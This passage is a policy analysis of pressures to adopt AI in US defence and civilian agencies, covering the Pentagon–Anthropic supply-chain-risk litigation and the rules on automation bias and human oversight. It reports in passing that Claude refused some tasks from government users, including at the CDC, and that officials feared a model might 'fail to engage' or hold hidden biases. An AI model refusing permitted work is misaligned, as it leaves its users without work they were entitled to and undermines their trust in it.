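Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a fuller model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger can rise with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. In the two-state example, better information instead makes the states safer when it reveals that accidents do more harm than they thought, so the effect of information depends on what a government learns. The 2016 model is about inventing a transformative technology, so it applies only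 loosely to armed forces that buy chatbots from the same few companies.

The two-state example also assumes that the rival could deploy at once. If the rival needs another year, a state can test for three months and still deploy first. Hegseth's memo claims that the United States is already ahead but does not estimate the gap. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts. China's leaders expect AI to be central to future wars, but these experts describe several technical obstacles to using it. Experts may complain about obstacles to get more money to overcome them, so their doubts do not prove that China will move slowly. Still, the articles suggest that American officials should estimate the gain from deploying first rather than assume it is large.

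Rivalry could also encourage over-trust, because a government that feels forced to deploy AI has a motive to believe that accidents will be rare. Police in Birmingham had little incentive to look for mistakes in material that supported a decision they had already made. A ministry that has promised to field a model within 30 days may have just as little incentive to look for faults in it. This effect is plausible, but none of the experiments on AI advice tested for it.

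### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and that autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

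Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. In effect, he was warning the customer against over-relying on his product. On surveillance, he thought that AI allowed kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

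The department objected to a company setting limits on lawful military action. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Limits on these uses could still cause disputes, because a contract can also apply to situations that nobody foresaw when signing it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

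America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the government's side, arguing that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. Anthropic had less control than this might suggest. It could not see the department's prompts or change a model after delivery, so the restrictions in its Pentagon usage policy existed only on paper.

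On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses, although his strategy had allowed until July to put that wording into contracts. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

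The government relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached different results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington DC |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
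| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It has no access once the model is deployed | It could build restrictions into the model through training |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the statute. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that she made her temporary order against the government permanent. She rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims and ruled for the agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

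In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reason to fear that a critical system might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had refused some tasks from government users. In the California case, government lawyers most often cited an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic later fixed the problem. The majority did not need to find that the company had bad motives because, the judges wrote, the law concerns what Anthropic does, "not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that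 openly builds safety limits into its products.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the Washington ruling does not bar civilian agencies from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. Unless and until Anthropic wins, contractors that rely on its models face legal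 risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### What the dispute reveals about risk

Hegseth was willing to give up a model whose capabilities he called "exquisite" rather than accept the vendor's two limits. His refusal does not show that the department used Claude, or planned to use any model, for the things those limits ruled out.

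Hegseth's department also seems to have judged similar risks very differently. In January he accepted imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. In March Michael justified the designation partly by warning that Claude might contain hidden biases or change its behaviour over time. The two positions are consistent if the department minds accidental failures less than a vendor's deliberate restrictions. But a soldier who depends on a model needs it to work, whatever might cause it to fail, and only testing can show whether it does.

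The 30-day deadline makes this harder. Anthropic cannot alter a deployed version of Claude, so it could impose a new restriction on the department only through a replacement model, which the department tests before approving. If those tests are thorough, the department does not have to rely on the vendor's good faith. It depends more on the vendor when it replaces models more often and has less time to test each one.

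Competition also puts pressure on AI companies to loosen their limits on military use. If every vendor insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have to accept them or do without the best models. But once one company agrees to all lawful uses, the others risk losing the contract if they refuse. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the department cut off Anthropic. In an internal memo quoted in the California ruling, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Those who see a vendor's limits as a safeguard will think this competition adds to the risk, but the Pentagon sees such limits as a danger to the mission.

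### Pressure without a rival

Civilian agencies can feel pressed to adopt AI by orders from above, demands for more output, staff cuts and attractive offers from vendors, even though an agency such as a benefits office does not risk defeat by an enemy if it waits six months.

The clearest statement by a civilian official comes from Gregory Zerzan, general counsel of the US Department of Transportation. In January 2026 the department's leaders discussed using Google's Gemini to draft federal regulations. According to meeting notes reviewed by ProPublica (2026), Zerzan said the department did not need perfect rules, or even very good ones. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* quotes him as saying that "good enough" would do.

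Zerzan also said that President Trump was "very excited" about the plan and that the department was "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". Wanting to be first involves a little rivalry, but no other agency gains if the department takes longer over a rule. The pressure in his remarks comes mostly from the president's interest and the wish to produce many rules.

The department's lawyers also gave a more ordinary reason to use the tools. ProPublica reports that Daniel Cohen, who invited staff to a demonstration, wrote that the tools would help rule writers do their job "better and faster". A rough first draft does little harm if experts then rework it. Zerzan's remarks at an internal meeting are not published policy, and they do not show that the department has issued a worse rule because of AI.

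Producing more drafts is dangerous because transport rules affect how safely people travel, and someone must notice if a draft leaves out a hazard. If software doubles the number of drafts but the number of engineers and lawyers stays the same, each draft gets half as much of their time, even though a "good enough" draft needs more correction than a careful one.

Staff cuts have a similar effect. In an invented example, ten officials together have 1,500 hours a month to review AI-drafted decisions, and each decision takes 20 minutes to check properly.

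| Situation | Decisions | Review hours | Share properly checked | Decisions not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten officials | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% | 0 |
| Six officials | 3,000 | 900 | 90% | 300 |
| Six officials, higher target | 4,500 | 900 | 60% | 1,800 |

The first four departures leave only a tenth of the decisions unchecked, because the office had time to spare. The higher target then increases the number of unchecked decisions sixfold. This can happen without any of the officials trusting the software more. A manager who approves both changes has accepted the risk on the officials' behalf, perhaps without realising it. The Pentagon's cut to Central Command's civilian-protection team is a real example.

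Vendors can make it easier for agencies to start using AI. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, announced an agreement with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Anthropic later gave national security customers free help with securing critical software. Such offers can be useful, particularly for agencies that could not otherwise afford to try a tool. But staff still need time to test the software and check its output, however low the price, and managers who budget only for the purchase may not allow for that time.

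An order from political leaders can also make agencies drop a model. Civilian agencies removed Claude within days of Trump's announcement on 27 February, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The federal personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. On 2 March the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not yet have a full list of the work that relied on Claude.

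Removing a model does not necessarily reduce over-reliance. Staff who had learned which tasks Claude did badly may have moved to another model whose weaknesses they did not know. By April, NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model, weeks after cutting off at least some access to the company's products, according to news reports cited in the ruling. Both the ban and the return may have had little to do with how often the models made mistakes in the agencies' work.

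The remedies for these pressures differ. Two rival armies may need an agreement that each can verify, because either could lose if it were the only one to take time for testing. The Transportation Department could test a drafting tool for another six months without asking anyone abroad to do the same. If it does not, the reason is its own budget, targets or instructions, all of which the government can change.

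### How to tell whether pressure mattered

Hegseth's memo and Zerzan's remarks show that some leaders knowingly put speed or quantity ahead of quality, but not that a particular office then took a risk it would otherwise have refused. Officials may ignore a memo, or may have been taking the same shortcuts for years. Several kinds of record could help settle the question, though each has a weakness.

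| Evidence | What it could show | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A written trade-off | Leaders knew about a risk and chose to accept it | The words may not have changed any decision |
| A skipped or shortened test | An office deployed a system knowing less about it | Too few testers, or an earlier test that covered the same ground |
| A waiver | A named official set aside a named requirement | The requirement may have been out of date |
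| A comparison between agencies | Offices under more pressure tested less | The offices may do different work |

A comparison of offices with and without pressure to adopt AI is the most useful of these kinds of evidence if it covers the period before the pressure began. Suppose some offices completed all planned tests for 80% of new models before a 30-day deadline was introduced and for 50% afterwards. Over the same period, similar offices with no deadline went from 80% to 70%. The share of fully tested models fell by 30 percentage points in the first group, but it would probably have fallen by 10 without the deadline, so the deadline accounts for about 20.

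Fewer tests do not always mean more harm, because some tests find nothing. An investigator would also have to count the serious errors that staff found after deployment and check that each office looked equally hard for errors. Otherwise, the office that trusted its software most would report the fewest problems and seem the safest.

In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which created a rough natural experiment. Offices that used Claude had to replace it quickly, while others already used a different company's model. If these offices tested their new models less than the others tested theirs, the deadline would be a likely reason, because the offices did not choose it. Offices that used Claude may have done more demanding work, so an investigator would have to compare offices with similar tasks.

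The best evidence that pressure led an institution to accept more risk in a particular case would be a record of a safer option that someone turned down. If a tester asks for six weeks and a manager grants two, citing the deadline, the pressure has shortened the test. If nobody asked for more time, it is unclear whether two weeks was enough or staff had learned not to ask.

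## What rules now govern officials' reliance on AI?

A rule that requires testing helps a tester who wants six weeks argue against a manager's deadline. US civilian agencies have such a rule, and the European Union has passed a law that explicitly mentions automation bias. But most of the EU law's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and the US rule excludes most of the software that a military headquarters would use to choose targets.

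The rules also differ in how binding they are. Courts or regulators can enforce a law against a public body. An internal policy, such as a budget-office memo, binds officials as employees, but the government that wrote it can waive or rewrite it. Nobody can enforce a voluntary commitment, such as a declaration that several states endorse.

### The EU law that names automation bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes heavy requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, and some used in policing, migration and asylum. The classification depends on what a system is for, so it covers both generative and older systems.

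Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

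*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that wording. One problem is that people can know about a bias and still show it. A supplier might satisfy the text with an on-screen warning and a page in the manual, but a caseworker who had read both could still accept a faulty summary when tired. The supplier also controls only the software, while the office using it sets the caseload and deadlines.

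Article 26 requires that office, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The office must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system is used to help make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. None of these duties sets a minimum time for each review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer.

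Article 14 has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

The high-risk duties may not apply to a summarisation tool. Article 6 exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment, if they pose no significant risk and do not profile people. Software that puts a claimant's documents in date order would probably qualify. A tool that condenses them is harder to classify, because it may leave out the document that matters most. The supplier makes the first judgement about whether its product qualifies.

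Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law delayed them when it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as migration and essential services (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). Public bodies can prepare in the meantime, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guideline on Article 14.

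Until then, people in the EU can rely on its data-protection law, the GDPR. With some exceptions, it gives them a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An official's signature may not be enough to take a decision outside this rule. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A court might apply the same reasoning to an AI recommendation to refuse a benefit, though less easily to a summary that recommends nothing.

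### The American test for high-impact AI

The main American rule is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It binds federal agencies, including in their use of generative AI, but does not bind a state unemployment office that buys the same tools.

The memo's strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as someone's rights, safety or access to services. AI that plays this role in decisions on federal benefits, asylum or federal employment is presumed to be high-impact unless an agency official explains in writing why a particular use does not meet the definition.

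Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put seven practices in place for high-impact AI.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system before use, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes | If the agency cannot see inside a vendor's model, it can test the outputs |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and likely effects, and have someone outside the development team review them | The reviewer works for the same agency |
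| Monitoring | Look for harm and falling performance after deployment | Testing and human review "where feasible" |
| Training | Train staff periodically on the specific system | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight "suitable" for the use, with a fail-safe | A fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
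| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | "Where appropriate" |

An agency that does not follow these practices must stop using the AI function. The person who accepts the risk must sign the impact assessment, which makes the agency's acceptance of the risk explicit.

The memo requires agencies to test the AI and to train and assess the people who use it, but it does not explicitly require them to count how many of the AI's errors those people catch. The official who signs may therefore still be guessing how reliable the reviewers are.

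An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to the budget office within 30 days and review it every year. The agency must normally publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them and they are limited in size and duration, but they must still follow the practices where practical. The memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot.

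The memo also creates no rights for the public. A claimant who suspects that an agency skipped a test cannot sue under the memo, though other laws may allow an appeal against the decision.

### How agencies complied

When the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn or retired four others. The Labor Department had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete and monitoring rules were still being developed.

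The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory as not high-impact, so the seven requirements no longer applied to them. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records tool. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But an agency that wanted to avoid the requirements would also have a reason to reclassify.

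The Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, according to FedScoop. The waiver covered a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the department classed the tool as not high-impact. An agency that reclassifies a tool as not high-impact does not need a waiver, so the small number of waivers is not evidence that agencies followed the rules. Five departments had neither replied nor published an update: Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Transportation. Transportation's leaders had discussed using Gemini to draft regulations.

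An inventory also shows only what an agency reports about itself. The Treasury's inspector general examined five high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select cases. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no documented tests of data quality, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. Staff said they had checked the data, so part of the problem may be poor record-keeping. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026. Nothing in the account suggests that these systems generate text.

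Outside scrutiny also depends on agencies publishing their inventories. The Small Business Administration missed the January deadline and published its first inventory in March 2026. FedScoop reports that the GAO criticised the agency for not consistently following the reporting rules.

### When human review removes the other safeguards

On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that they had been too cautious about AI. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasons that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data behind the output, evaluates its logic and adopts it. In that case the use is not high-impact, so M-25-21 does not require the agency to test the tool, assess its impact or monitor it.

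M-25-21 allows an agency to classify AI as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. OPM accepts that human oversight alone does not remove the label. In its view, the label depends on whether a proper review gives the decision its own justification.

According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, the exemption for screening applicants applies only when the deciding official reviews the underlying record rather than relying solely on the summary. The exemption is reasonable if that review happens, because an official who reads a whole application and reaches a conclusion from it does not depend much on a summary.

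Meeting this condition takes a lot of staff time. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and each application takes 15 minutes to read, so reading them all takes 100 hours. If the AI ranks the applicants and an official reads only the top 40, the work takes 10 hours, but nobody has independently reviewed the other 360 records. If the official reads all 400, the AI saves little time. An agency that claims the exemption and reports a large time saving should explain how it met the condition and still saved that time.

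Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that an AI summary or recommendation can greatly influence who gets a job without counting as high-impact. An agency is then exempt from M-25-21's monitoring requirement because it assumes that officials review applications independently, although monitoring might have shown that they do not.

The wording of the Department of Homeland Security's AI directive creates a similar difficulty. The directive prohibits staff from relying "solely" on AI outputs to make arrests or deny government benefits, so an official who glances at an output and agrees with it could claim that a person made the decision. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department has also revised the directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including this prohibition, where other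 law and government-wide policy allow it.

### Keeping the draft

Investigators need to see an AI summary to judge whether an official over-relied on it. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on 21 August, explains when American agencies must keep one. Using a chatbot does not in itself create a federal record, but a prompt or output probably becomes one if staff save it in an agency system and use it for official business. Search results that staff don't act on and rough drafts they don't circulate are probably not records.

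Agencies may not keep an AI summary for long, even if it counts as a record. The National Archives allows them to destroy "intermediary" records, those used to create a later record, once the later one exists. An agency might treat an AI summary as intermediary and delete it after the official writes the decision. If the decision later proves wrong, nobody could tell whether the official had copied the model's mistake or made a new one.

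California has a stricter law for police reports. Under Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, an officer who uses AI to write a report must disclose this in the report and sign a statement that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. A defence lawyer who obtains both versions can see what the officer changed. If a detail invented by the AI remains in the final report, that would be good evidence that the officer failed to check the draft. An unchanged draft would not prove this by itself, since the draft might have been accurate.

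Federal agencies also write their own rules for generative AI. The Department of the Interior (2026) tells staff to understand how models produce hallucinations and to use appropriate judgement when they interpret the output. In its compliance plan, the National Archives (2025) requires human review and validation of every AI-generated output. This duty is much broader than the one in M-25-21, but it applies only to that agency's staff and contractors. The US Army requires its system owners to manage records of users' prompts and AI-generated content, according to ExecutiveGov.

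### Britain, Canada and Australia

British departments rely more on guidance. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles, including meaningful human control at the right stages. It advises officials but gives the public no new rights. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish details of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The standard is government policy rather than law and has exemptions for sensitive information.

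The British standard's test, "significantly influence", is broader than the American memo's "principal basis", so an asylum summary fits more easily under the British standard. But the British standard mainly requires a department to describe its tool, whereas the American memo requires tests and allows the government to shut down a tool that fails to comply.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides safeguards for decisions that significantly affect someone and have no "meaningful human involvement", including the right to challenge the decision and obtain human intervention. An official who reads an AI summary and then decides the case will usually be meaningfully involved, so these safeguards offer little protection against an error in the summary.

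Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal policy that binds most federal departments, also covers tools that only support a decision. Departments rate each system's potential impact from one to four, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels. When a contractor supplies the software, the department must keep the right to access and test it. This requirement doesn't help when a department buys a finished report whose author used such a tool, as happened with Deloitte in Australia.

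Australia's Digital Transformation Agency addresses that problem with model contract clauses. They require a supplier to tell the government about its use of AI in providing a service. An agency can then ask for extra checks on generated text. The clauses bind a supplier only if the agency includes them in the contract.

### A summary in a benefits claim

Suppose a language model summarises the medical file of someone applying for a disability payment. The summary leaves out a specialist's report that supports the claim, and an official refuses the payment. The office's duties depend on where it is and how it classifies the tool.

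| Duty | US federal agency, high-impact | US federal agency, not high-impact | EU public authority, high-risk (from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Yes | Not under M-25-21 | Yes, mainly by the supplier |
| Human review | Oversight suitable for the use | Agency policy only | Trained people with authority to override the tool |
| Staff training | Periodic and specific to the tool | Agency policy only | Necessary training for those who oversee the tool |
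| Tell the claimant about the AI | Not among the seven practices | Not under M-25-21 | Yes |
| Records | Impact assessment; perhaps the summary | Perhaps the summary | Automatic logs for at least six months |
| Appeal | Human review and appeal when appropriate | Existing benefits law | Right to an explanation, plus national law on appeals |
| Stop the tool | If the agency does not follow the practices | No specific duty | If the tool appears to pose a risk |

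The agency in the second column might have put its tool there because officials are supposed to read the full file. If the official in this case read only the summary, that reason was false, but no test or monitoring under M-25-21 would reveal that.

No rule in the three columns explicitly requires the official to open the specialist's report. An agency could add this duty to its own procedures. The Home Office, for example, requires users of its asylum search tool to open the full policy document.

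The claimant could still win an appeal by resubmitting the specialist's report, but that would correct only one decision and wouldn't reveal that the tool caused the mistake. If the American agency didn't tell the claimant about the AI and deleted the summary as an intermediary record, neither the claimant nor the appeals officer will have much reason to check whether the tool left similar reports out of other files.

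### The rules for armed forces

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The US memo M-25-21 has a narrower exclusion: it covers the Defense Department, but not AI that forms part of a national security system, such as software for intelligence work or for commanding forces. A Pentagon personnel office could therefore have to test a hiring tool. But the department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has tested the tool.

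M-25-21 presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including the use of force that could seriously injure people. This presumption will rarely affect a military strike, because the targeting software will nearly always be part of a national security system. For such systems, the Office of Management and Budget refers agencies to the Pentagon's policies, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

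Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, training and clear procedures for switching weapon functions on and off. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that American diplomats prefer this flexible standard to fixed limits that could constrain operations.

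The directive governs weapons, including some functions that help their operators, such as pointing out possible targets, but its reach over separate decision-support software is limited. If a commander uses a language model's summary to choose a building and then enters the building's coordinates into a missile, the directive governs how the missile behaves but sets no standard for the summary. Other Pentagon policies on responsible AI are broader, but Hegseth ordered the department in his acceleration strategy to align its AI guidance with the push for speed.

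Congress has set some rules in its annual defence authorisation acts. The act for fiscal 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 ordered the defence department to create a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The nuclear provision covers how the president's decision is carried out, so it would not stop a model from summarising the intelligence the president reads before deciding.

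Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including decision support, and requires named senior officers to take responsibility for ethical risks. It is an internal policy, so a civilian harmed by a strike cannot invoke it as they could a law.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy deals with over-reliance most directly. The United States launched the legally non-binding declaration in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agreed to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration explicitly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons.

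### What the UN talks agreed

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. A draft text, CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", which it listed separately from bias in data. It also called for realistic tests and for training operators and those in the chain of command.

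The expert group met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from June. At the second session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the text's references to preventing and mitigating bias, along with provisions to make weapons predictable and explainable.

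The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Countries agreed instead to spend two years developing an instrument and to decide later whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, and the UN's disarmament chief called it a significant achievement. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

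Even a binding treaty might not cover an AI-generated intelligence summary, because the talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. When software recommends a target and a person approves it, a government could argue that the person selected the target.

| Rule | Kind | Position in December 2026 | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law | Most apply from December 2027, others from August 2028 | National regulators; each member state decides how far they can fine public bodies |
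| EU data-protection law | Law | Applies now | Data-protection authorities and courts |
| M-25-21 | Internal policy | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 | The budget office and each agency's own leaders |
| Canada's directive | Internal policy | Applies now | The Canadian government |
| Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy | Applies to weapons | The Pentagon |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary commitment | Not binding | Nobody |
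| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Under discussion | Two-year mandate agreed | Nobody yet |

### A summary in a strike recommendation

Suppose a language model summarises American intelligence on a walled compound but leaves out an analyst's note that the site may have become a school. A targeting officer adds the summary to a strike recommendation, a lawyer reviews it and a commander approves the attack.

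Before the strike, the department should have tested the software under its own policies. M-25-21 does not require a test, because the software is part of a national security system. Directive 3000.09 may require tests of the missile, but those tests would not show how often the language model leaves out an analyst's doubts.

If an officer, a lawyer and a commander all review a recommendation but have only a summary of the intelligence, three reviews may be no better than one. US Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require any of the three to read the original intelligence. The Political Declaration commits states to training against automation bias, but it gives no remedy to an officer who never received that training.

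The law of war applies at every stage. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, whatever software they use. This is the strongest rule in the example, because it binds the state and serious violations can be crimes. But what is feasible depends on the circumstances. A commander might argue there was no time to open the original records. An investigator would then have to decide whether the lack of time was unavoidable or resulted from an order to strike quickly.

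The people in the building have no right to know that software helped to choose it as a target, and they cannot appeal before the strike. An inquiry afterwards would need the summary, the analyst's note and a record of which documents each person opened. Federal records law covers the Defense Department, so some of this material may survive, but it could be kept secret from the victims' families for years.

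Congress could extend the duty of human judgement from weapons to the software behind them. As introduced, a Senate bill would cover autonomous weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, acquires or operates. Each would have to allow commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. A commander who approves a strike based on a faulty summary already bears much of that responsibility, so the bill would change more if officials read it as requiring the software to show the commander the analyst's note.

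## Do these safeguards reduce over-reliance?

Most rules on AI in government rely on a person to catch its mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt. For example, an agency might refuse to buy software that gets one case in ten wrong, yet accept it if an official must sign each decision, even though the signature prevents harm only if the official finds the errors.

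Green cites evidence that letting people override an algorithm, explaining its output to them or training them rarely fixes over-reliance. That evidence predates the wide use of language models. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on a practical obstacle, that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that its form of oversight works and to submit that evidence to public review.

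The main counterargument is that human review can work when reviewers have the time, information, skill and authority to reject a tool's advice. Green himself notes that staff at the American child-maltreatment hotline, who had other information about each family, overrode many of their tool's errors. The safety group in Birmingham had the authority to reject police advice, but could not tell that some of it came from Copilot.

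Kahn agrees with Green that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, but she is more hopeful about armed forces. Unlike a company selling software to the public, they can control how their people train, how they test a system and what procedures they follow. This addresses Green's concern only where a force uses that control well. A commander who assigns one officer to approve hundreds of targets a day worsens the conditions for human review.

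### How the measures are supposed to work

Most safeguards are meant to change one of three things that determine whether a self-interested reader checks an output: how likely the reader thinks an error is, how much the reader personally stands to lose from one, or how much time and effort checking takes.

| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Gives the reader a judgement to compare with the AI's |
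| Prompts to deliberate | Make some thought compulsory |
| Warnings | Raise the perceived chance of error for every output |
| Stated uncertainty | Raises it for the outputs marked as doubtful |
| Sources and explanations | Lower the cost of checking, if they show the reader where to look |
| Independent verification | Adds a check by another person or program |
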